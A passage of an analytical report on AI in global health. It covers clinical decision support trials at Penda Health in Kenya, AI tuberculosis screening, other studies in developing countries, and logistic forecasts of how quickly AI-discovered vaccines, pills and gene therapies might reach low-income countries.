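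This is encouraging, because many tuberculosis patients die when treatment is delayed. But the difference between 1.1% and 3.0% is only about ten people, far too few to show whether the X-rays saved lives. The result also can't be attributed to the software alone, since patients in the third group got an X-ray on the spot as well as software to read it.

These tools are well past the pilot stage. The Global Fund planned to spend about $193 million on AI-supported tuberculosis screening in more than 20 countries between 2021 and 2025. But the software replaces only the person who reads the image. A health service still has to buy the X-ray machine, drive it to the village and pay for the sputum tests. In the model of Brazil's patients described earlier, removing delay before diagnosis prevented far more deaths than making tests more accurate. AI will therefore save more lives here if it lets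 teams go out and find people sooner than if it only reads the X-rays of patients who have already come to a hospital.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

The best evidence on AI advice for clinicians comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and an internship and often has no doctor to consult.

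Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes and a summary of Kenyan guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up warns of a serious error and stays until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician makes the final decision in every case.

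In the first large study, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and independent doctors judged the notes from both groups' visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. The reduction in treatment errors meant one fewer visit with such an error for every 14 visits, which implies that more than half of the visits without AI had a treatment error. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

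Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. A more serious problem is that the doctors judged care from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. But some of the errors, such as prescribing the wrong drug, would be real regardless of the notes.

A randomized trial followed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 of Penda's clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed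 within 14 days.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Patients with a fever who got antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| New high blood pressure patients who started treatment | 17% | 24% |
| Died or went into hospital | 0.3% | 0.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The first row looks slightly bad for AI, but after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Both results can be right because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. If its patients tended to do worse for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the likely effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which rules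 out a large benefit but not a small one.

The tool did improve clinicians' decisions, at least as recorded in their notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. Better plans may have made little difference to health within two weeks because most patients had mild illnesses that would have passed anyway. The researchers estimated that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest fall in deaths and hospital stays.

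A trial of this size can also miss rare but important cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a heart murmur in a baby and credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One such case among thousands of coughs and fevers would barely change the averages.

### Better decisions and better health

Most other trials in low- and middle-income countries have measured decisions or services rather than patients' health. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI improved doctors' diagnoses in Pakistan. In China, Tao and colleagues tried a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. In India, Aditya Mate and colleagues used software to choose which mothers a charity should phone to keep them listening to its recorded health messages. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with Sierra Leone's government on software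 that allocates scarce medicines among health facilities.

| Place | Scale | Approximate result | Did it measure health? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | About 60 doctors, on written cases | Average score of 71% with AI and 43% without | No |
| China | About 2,000 patients | Specialist visits fell from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes | No |
| India | 23,000 mothers | 30% fewer mothers stopped listening | No |
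| Sierra Leone | More than 1,000 facilities | Use of the allocated medicines rose by about a fifth | No |

The Pakistani result is the most striking but probably the least useful guide to practice, because written vignettes test only what doctors know. In a second Pakistani experiment, researchers planted errors in the AI's advice for half of the cases, and doctors' average score fell from about 85% to 73%. All of these doctors had been trained in using AI, so warning doctors to be careful may not be enough.

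The Sierra Leone result is closer to a health outcome, because a child with malaria is likely to benefit when a clinic has malaria medicine to give. The study compared districts that used the software with districts that did not, but it was not a randomized trial. The gains also occurred in a system that already had some medicines. Software can direct a scarce drug to the clinic that needs it most, but another clinic may then get less of it.

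According to epocrates, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers behind the Penda trial, says that AI clearly improves some clinical decisions, but that turning better decisions into measurable benefit for patients is much harder. That seems a fair reading of the evidence up to late 2026.

### Which steps are information problems

AI is most likely to help where a patient is lost because someone did not know something. The table sorts the usual causes of loss at each step of the care cascade by whether they come from a lack of knowledge.

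| Step | Causes that information could fix | Causes that it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking care | Not knowing that a long cough is serious | Lost wages, distrust of the clinic |
| Reaching a clinic | Going to one that cannot do the test | Bus fares, distance, war |
| Finding staff and drugs | Poor forecasts, drugs in the wrong district | No money for wages or drugs |
| Getting the right diagnosis | Missed symptoms, nobody to read the X-ray | No X-ray machine or laboratory |
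| Getting the right treatment | Not knowing the guideline | Habit, profit, wrong guesses about what patients want |
| Finishing treatment | Not knowing who has stopped coming | Side effects, hunger, travel costs |

In the earlier example, 80% of children with diarrhoea pass each of five steps, so 33% get proper treatment. Suppose AI halves the failures at three of those steps: finding salts in stock, being given them, and getting the right instructions. The pass rate at each of the three rises to 90%, and the share of children treated properly rises to 47%. If salts are out of stock because the clinic has no money, AI improves only the other two steps, and the share rises only to 41%. Even perfect performance at all three steps would raise it only to 64%, since some children would still never reach the clinic and some would not drink the solution at home.

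A rise from 33% to 47% would be a very large achievement, so the optimists' case does not require AI to fix everything. But some of the information problems do not need much intelligence to solve. An official can use simple arithmetic to correct an order for the months when a clinic had no stock, but needs to know how long the stock was out. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026) reports that Rwanda opened a national centre in April 2025 that collects health data in real time. Such a system may be more useful than a more sophisticated forecast.

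Good forecasts can also fail to prevent shortages if the organization stays the same. In the Zambian experiment described earlier, adding a planner helped much less than adding a planner and closing the district stores. An AI planner would be cheaper than a human one and perhaps better, but somebody would still have to close the stores.

### When the clinician already knows

More advice may achieve little with clinicians who already know the right treatment but do not give it. Most of the Indian providers who knew that antibiotics were wrong for simple diarrhoea gave them anyway.

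The Penda trial found a similar gap between advice and action, even when the advice was on the clinician's screen. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's advice to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Antibiotic prescribing for fever did not clearly change, which fits this pattern. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this prescribing habit may be too deeply ingrained, although few of the patients had a high fever.

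Management seems to make AI advice more effective. Clinicians had to ask an early version of Penda's tool for help, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's managers actively encouraged clinicians to use the newer version, and Korom and colleagues found that its effect then grew. The share of visits with a first red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid errors.

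In 2019 and 2020, before it used AI, Penda introduced simple automatic reminders for common conditions alongside other quality programmes. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. A company that audits its staff can do this, but an unqualified practitioner in a Bihar village has no manager and usually no electronic records, so nobody would notice if he ignored automatic alerts.

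AI could instead advise patients and their families. Actors in India were much more likely to get rehydration salts when they showed the clinician a photo of the salts. A phone assistant that told a father to ask for the salts by name might have a similar effect, and the clinician would not have to install anything. A randomized trial could test this cheaply. However, the assistant would not reach families without phones, whose children are often the most likely to die.

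### Objections and replies

Weak data and poor internet connections are the most obvious obstacles. AI Consult needs a computer, a connection and a clinician who types good notes, while many rural clinics still use paper registers. The model also can't consider how long a child has been ill if the nurse never asks. But some X-ray software runs on a laptop without a connection, and a health worker can describe a case aloud to a phone instead of typing.

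AI models also tend to do worse in languages with little written text. More than 90% of early language models' training data came from English sources, according to allAfrica. The Gates Foundation has set aside about 10% of its $1 billion for basic digital resources, including data in neglected languages. The problem may be shrinking for more widely spoken languages. Samuel Rutunda and colleagues collected questions from community health workers in Rwanda, and reviewers preferred several models' answers to those of local clinicians. The models did nearly as well in Kinyarwanda. But Kinyarwanda has more than 10 million speakers and a government keen on AI, so the result may not extend to a language with 50,000 speakers.

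Advice in the right language can still be wrong for the place, for example if it recommends a scan that the nearest hospital cannot do. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a project in which Rwandan doctors and nurses are testing an American medical AI tool so that its maker can adapt it.

Running costs look like a weaker objection than they did a few years ago. The model cost Penda about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper ones. Those savings exceeded the cost of the model, but the figures leave out the computers, electronic records and support staff that Penda already had and most public clinics would have to pay for. Free credits from an AI company also help only while the company keeps giving them.

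The oldest worry is that pilot projects never spread. By 2012 Uganda had so many small digital health projects, often doing the same thing in different districts, that its health ministry ordered a halt to new ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reports a related complaint from some critics, that many of the AI tools the Gates Foundation promotes are largely untested. The foundation's own account of handheld ultrasound, *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya* (2026), acknowledges that getting the device to a trained health worker takes a large partnership. The best counterexample is tuberculosis X-ray software, which spread because it did the work of specialists whom clinics lacked, WHO recommended it, and a large donor paid for it.

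Optimists can also fairly object that the Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since overtaken. A newer model would probably catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms. But most of GPT-4o's red alerts were already sound, and clinicians fully followed few of them. Stronger models may therefore help more with tasks that don't require changing a clinician's mind, such as reading X-rays or deciding which clinic gets the next drug delivery.

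## Forecasts for three kinds of AI-discovered treatment

One formula that accounts for late launches, slow uptake, stalled coverage and poor care can produce forecasts for new treatments from the record of older ones. The forecasts below cover three hypothetical products in low-income countries: a one-dose vaccine bought by donors, a patented daily pill for a chronic disease, and a gene therapy given in hospital.

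### A model of uptake

Coverage of a new product usually rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. A logistic curve has this shape. If $t$ is the number of years since the first approval anywhere, then

$$\text{realized benefit} = \frac{q \times K}{1 + e^{-r(t - L - h)}}$$

Here $K$ is the coverage ceiling, $L$ is the launch lag, $h$ is the number of years from launch to half the ceiling, and $r$ sets how steeply coverage rises. The last input, $q$, is the share of people reached who get the full health gain. The formula gives a small positive number before launch, so the forecasts use zero until year $L$.

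Suppose the ceiling is 80%, the launch lag is 3 years, $h$ is 6 years and $r$ is 0.5. Coverage reaches half its ceiling in year 9. Coverage is 0.8 ÷ (1 + e²), or about 10%, in year 5 and about 50% in year 10. If 80% of the people reached get the full gain, realized benefit in year 10 is 40%.

Curves like this fit real rollouts well. Kazemi, Bragazzi and Kong (2022), in *Assessing Inequities in COVID-19 Vaccine Roll-Out Strategy Programs*, fitted one to COVID-19 vaccination in each of 142 countries, and the curves explained 99% of the variation on average. Haiti had the steepest curve but the fewest doses per person, because its curve quickly levelled off at a very low ceiling. The ceiling therefore matters as much as the speed. *Temporal Models for Demographic and Global Health Outcomes in Multiple Populations* describes a similar model of contraceptive use that gives each country its own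 ceiling and speed.

Coverage can fall after it rises, which a logistic curve cannot represent. *Beyond new vaccine introduction* looked at 15 African countries where pneumococcal vaccine coverage passed 80% within a year of introduction. A year later, coverage had dropped in seven of them.

For a group of countries, $L$ ends when the first country launches the product, and $h$ includes the time the others take to launch it. The forecasts use $r = 3/h$ to limit the number of guesses, so coverage starts at about 5% of its ceiling.

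### Inputs for the vaccine

Of the three forecasts, the one for the vaccine has the best evidence. Luthra, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries*, timed the introduction of vaccines against six diseases in 69 countries. They defined a vaccine's target coverage in each country as roughly the country's existing coverage with DTP3, the third dose of the basic infant vaccine. The first three rows of this table come from their figures.

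| Vaccine | Years from first licence to first launch | Years from launch to half of target coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Five-in-one vaccine, which includes Hib | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Pneumococcal, counted from its first version | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Pneumococcal, counted from the versions suited to poor countries | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Meningitis A campaigns | 0.6 | About 4 |

The last figure comes from fitting the curve to the number of people vaccinated with MenAfriVac. *Regions* (2011) reported nearly 20 million in the first three countries by June 2011. *Elimination of Epidemic Meningitis in the African Region* gives more than 235 million by November 2015, and *Meningococcal A conjugate vaccine coverage in the meningitis belt of Africa* (Bender, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives almost 350 million by the end of 2019. If 350 million was the ceiling, the campaigns reached half of it in about four years, with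 an $r$ of 0.8. The shortcut of 3 divided by $h$ gives 0.75. The five-in-one vaccine took seven years to go from half of its target to nearly all of it, which implies an $r$ of 0.3 to 0.5, and the shortcut gives 0.37, within that range.

The low case is based on the timing of the five-in-one vaccine, the central case on that of the later pneumococcal vaccines, and the high case on that of MenAfriVac. The central case is somewhat optimistic, because an earlier pneumococcal vaccine had made it easier to introduce the later ones and because most of the countries in the study were richer than today's low-income group.

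The central case sets the ceiling at 70%, the recent level of DTP3 coverage in low-income countries. *Measuring routine childhood vaccination coverage in 204 countries and territories, 1980–2019* supports this choice. It reports that 104 of the 125 countries that introduced pneumococcal vaccine before 2015 had brought its coverage to within five percentage points of DTP3 coverage by 2019.

The other two ceilings come from coverage of MenAfriVac. Bender and colleagues estimate that in 2021 median coverage was 83% among people aged 1 to 29, but only 46% among children aged 1 to 4. Many of these children were born after the vaccination campaigns, in countries that had not added the vaccine to their routine schedules. Coverage of a new vaccine could be similarly low among young children once donors shift their attention.

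The values of $q$ (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9) are judgements. They are below 1 partly because some doses spoil, but mainly because the children who miss out tend to be at higher risk. If 70% of children get the vaccine and the other 30% face twice the risk of dying from the disease, the vaccine delivers 54% of the benefit it would have if every child got it, which is equivalent to a $q$ of 0.77.

### Inputs for the pill and the gene therapy

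Dolutegravir, an HIV drug, shows how quickly a patented daily pill can spread in good conditions. American regulators approved it in 2013, and clinics in West Africa began using it in 2019. *Disparities in dolutegravir utilisation in children, adolescents and young adults* followed 3,350 patients aged up to 24 at nine of those clinics and found that 56% had started it within two years. In South Africa, a middle-income country, the share of new HIV patients taking it rose from 19% to 80% in about a year, according to *Implementation and outcomes of dolutegravir-based first-line antiretroviral therapy for people with HIV*.

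But dolutegravir replaced older pills in clinics that were already treating HIV, and few chronic diseases have a comparable treatment programme in low-income countries. The high case therefore uses only the six-year launch lag from dolutegravir. It bases uptake on the regions of Bangladesh where control of high blood pressure rose from 15% to 56% in six years, which suggests a ceiling of 56% and an $h$ of 3.

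The central case uses a launch lag of nine years, the time it took for a quarter of new drugs to reach the average low-income country in the study by Cockburn's team. Its ceiling is 20%, roughly the share of people with hepatitis C whom health services had treated by 2022. That share may still rise, but *Diffusion of subsidized ACTs in accredited drug shops in Tanzania* cites research in which new products eventually reached only a third as much of the market in developing countries as in developed ones. $h$ is 8, on the assumption that the pill spreads about as fast as the five-in-one vaccine did. The low case, in which nobody launches the pill until its patent has expired, is based entirely on judgement.

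The central case, in which the pill reaches 15% coverage 11 years after launch, could still be too optimistic. *Development, launch, and scale-up of health products* (Mao, Hodges and colleagues, 2025) traced 59 products and found that treatments took a median of 21 years to get from their first launch in a developing country to 20% uptake. Preventive products took about three years, or five if COVID-19 products are excluded. The 21-year figure is rough, because the researchers had the date of 20% uptake for fewer than half of all the products and estimated the rest using medians from similar ones.

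None of those 59 products was a gene therapy. The nearest precedent is a cancer treatment made from patients' own immune cells. American regulators approved it in 2017, and Indian regulators approved a cheaper version in 2023. The high case uses that six-year lag, although India is richer than any low-income country and has many more specialist hospitals. The other inputs for gene therapy are guesses.

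### The forecasts

J marks an input that is a judgement. The last three columns give realized benefit in low-income countries, counted from the product's first approval anywhere.

| Product and case | $L$ | $h$ | $K$ | $q$ | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, low | 5.3 | 8.2 | 46% | 0.7 J | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| Vaccine, central | 2.0 | 6.1 | 70% | 0.8 J | 10% | 40% | 56% |
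| Vaccine, high | 0.6 | 4.0 | 83% | 0.9 J | 43% | 73% | 75% |
| Pill, low | 12 J | 10 J | 10% J | 0.5 J | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pill, central | 9 | 8 J | 20% | 0.6 J | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Pill, high | 6 | 3 | 56% | 0.9 J | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| Gene therapy, low | Never J | – | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gene therapy, central | 15 J | 10 J | 2% J | 0.7 J | 0% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Gene therapy, high | 6 | 6 J | 5% J | 0.8 J | 0% | 1% | 4% |

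The low and high cases are scenarios, not statistical limits. The low case assumes that every input goes badly, and the high case assumes that every input goes well. The inputs could plausibly move together, because a determined donor would probably shorten the launch lag, speed up the rollout and raise the ceiling at the same time.

The central year-10 forecasts for the vaccine and the pill differ by a factor of about 50, so a single forecast for "AI-discovered treatments" would leave out most of the important information.

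### Which input matters most

This table starts from the vaccine's central case and changes one input at a time to its low or high value. With no changes, realized benefit is 40% in year 10 and 56% in year 20.

| Input changed | Year 10, low value | Year 10, high value | Year 20, low value | Year 20, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch lag ($L$) | 19% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Years to half the ceiling ($h$) | 27% | 53% | 54% | 56% |
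| Ceiling ($K$) | 26% | 48% | 37% | 66% |
| Share who get the full gain ($q$) | 35% | 45% | 49% | 63% |

The launch lag affects the ten-year result most, closely followed by the speed of uptake. By year 20 neither makes much difference, and the ceiling on coverage matters most. A donor with a ten-year target should therefore arrange supply before approval, while one who cares about the next generation of children should focus more on the families that vaccination programmes never reach.

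Raising any one of the pill's inputs from the central to the high value leaves realized benefit in year 10 below 3%. In the high case, it reaches 37% only because the pill launches sooner, spreads faster, reaches more people and works better for those who take it. A price cut alone would not bring about all four changes.

### Starting the clock at powerful AI

Amodei's ten years seem to start when powerful AI arrives, so the forecast also has to allow time for discovery and testing. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years between the start of research on a new technology and the first drug approved from it. Human trials began after 29 of those years, so most of the delay came before trials, at the stage where more intelligence might help most.

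Trials have been slow too. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that successful drugs in 2011–20 took about 10.5 years from the first trial to approval: 2.3 years in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 with the regulator. It also cites a study with a median of 8.3 years. Medicines for infectious diseases have been somewhat quicker. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, which used ten years of European registrations, found a median of 7.3 years. A quarter took 4.4 years or less, and two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months.

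The next table compares these European figures with Amodei's one year for a very effective drug. It shows the realized benefit ten years after powerful AI arrives, for a product whose development starts on the day of arrival.

| Years from powerful AI to approval | Vaccine, low | Vaccine, central | Vaccine, high | Pill, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Amodei's figure | 5% | 34% | 72% | 25% |
| 4.4, the fastest quarter of infectious-disease medicines | 2% | 13% | 51% | 0% |
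| 7.3, the median for those medicines | 0% | 4% | 14% | 0% |

The forecasts in the lower two rows are slightly too high because they leave no time for discovery. Even so, cutting development from 7.3 years to one raises the central forecast for the vaccine by 30 percentage points, more than any of the delivery inputs did in year 10. The number of people who benefit by the deadline therefore depends heavily on the speed of development as well as on delivery.

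The one-year figure is much less plausible for the pill. A one-year trial cannot show that a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, so the figure could hold only if regulators accepted a substitute measure such as lower cholesterol.

New treatments would also arrive throughout the decade. If every AI-discovered treatment were a one-dose vaccine, and regulators approved them at an even rate between years 1 and 10, the average realized benefit at the end of the decade would be about 11% in the central case and 36% in the high case. On the strict reading of Amodei's forecast, even vaccines that spread as fast as MenAfriVac would fall short of 50%, because the newest ones would have had too little time to reach people.

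### Counting health instead of products

The average across products can mislead because some diseases kill far more people than others. Suppose powerful AI leads to ten treatments: two vaccines, six pills and two gene therapies. We assume, as a judgement, that the vaccines account for 60% of the possible health gain in low-income countries, the pills for 38% and the gene therapies for 2%.

| Measure of realized benefit | Low | Central | High |
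|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years after each approval, averaged by product | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Ten years after each approval, weighted by health gain | 4% | 24% | 58% |
| Ten years after powerful AI, weighted by health gain | 1% | 7% | 23% |

The last row assumes that approvals of each kind arrive evenly between years 1 and 10.

Weighting by health gain nearly triples the central forecast, from 9% to 24%, but the result depends heavily on each treatment's assumed share of the gain. If the vaccines accounted for only 30% of the gain and the pills for 68%, the central forecast would be 13%. The shares could easily shift this way as child deaths fall and heart disease becomes more common in poor countries.

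Amodei's 50% figure is possible if each treatment has its own decade to spread, but only near the top of the range. If all treatments share a single decade, reaching 50% would require an unusual set of discoveries, in which very few treatments account for most of the possible health gain. A vaccine approved in the first year that spread like MenAfriVac would deliver 72% of its benefit by year ten. If that vaccine accounted for about 70% of all the possible health gain, it would reach 50% by itself. An early, one-dose vaccine against a major cause of death is therefore the most likely way for the single-decade forecast to come true.

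### How large a low percentage can be

Suppose a disease of infancy kills 600,000 children a year in low-income countries, and a new vaccine would prevent all of those deaths if every child got it properly. In the central case, the vaccine would save about 240,000 lives in year 10, about 830,000 over the first 10 years, and around 4 million over 20 years. Even in the low case, it would save about 42,000 lives in year 10.

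Even if delivery never improves, approving the same vaccine one year earlier would save about 335,000 more children by the end of the same 20-year period.

Forecasts for real vaccines have also been large in absolute terms. *Regions* reported a forecast that using MenAfriVac in seven African countries would prevent about 1 million cases of meningitis in a decade.

The pill's benefit looks much smaller as a percentage than as a number of lives saved. If the pill could prevent 1 million deaths a year in low-income countries, in the central case it would save only about 8,000 people in year 10 but about 90,000 in year 20, a number few health programmes reach in a year.

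### Early signs to watch

The forecasts should change well before anyone can measure coverage in year 10. The best early sign for a vaccine is whether WHO recommends it and donors fund it before its first licence. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) studied four vaccines and three malaria products. Countries began using a product at about twice the rate once WHO had made an initial recommendation. For the five products that received a recommendation, it came an average of 5.8 years after approval. Major funding took an average of 8.4 years for all seven.

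This association may not be causal, because WHO may recommend products that countries already want. But Luthra and colleagues also found that launches were fastest when WHO's advisers or Gavi's board had acted before the vaccine was licensed. If an AI-discovered vaccine has support from both by the time it is licensed, a launch lag of two years or less is a reasonable forecast. If it has support from neither, a lag of five years is a safer forecast, and the central forecast for year 10 falls from 40% to about 20%.

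Modern malaria drugs are an encouraging example. Brooks and colleagues found that 18% of low-income countries had begun using artemisinin-based combinations five years after approval, and 70% after ten. Adoption was much slower for every vaccine in their study. Older malaria drugs were failing as the parasite became resistant, so governments had an urgent reason to switch. Countries could adopt an AI-discovered drug as quickly if it replaces one that is failing.

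For a pill, a licence granted before or soon after approval that lets generic makers supply low-income countries would justify shortening the forecast launch lag from nine years towards six. According to *Projected Uptake of New Antiretroviral (ARV) Medicines in Adults*, generic makers told the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates such licences, that they expected to introduce dolutegravir tablets by the end of 2017, about four years after American approval. Only a funded programme to find and treat patients would justify raising the forecast ceiling.

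Years before any approval, trial registries will show which diseases AI-discovered drugs target. Anthropic's *beneficial deployments* observes that scientists already understand many neglected diseases well enough to develop drugs for them. If so, some of these drugs should enter human trials soon. A run of new trials for malaria, tuberculosis and newborn infections would raise the weighted forecast, but more trials of obesity and psoriasis drugs would not. The coming American decision on zasocitinib will provide almost no evidence about low-income countries, whether or not the drug is approved.

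If drugs that enter phase 1 in 2027 start winning approval by 2030, the seven-year median trial time is out of date and the vaccine's forecast should move towards the one-year row. If approvals don't come until 2034, that would mean powerful AI had done little to shorten testing.

DTP3 coverage in low-income countries is the simplest sign to follow, because WHO and UNICEF publish new estimates every July. Each drop of ten percentage points in coverage would lower the vaccine's central forecast for year 10 by about six points, however good the vaccine is.
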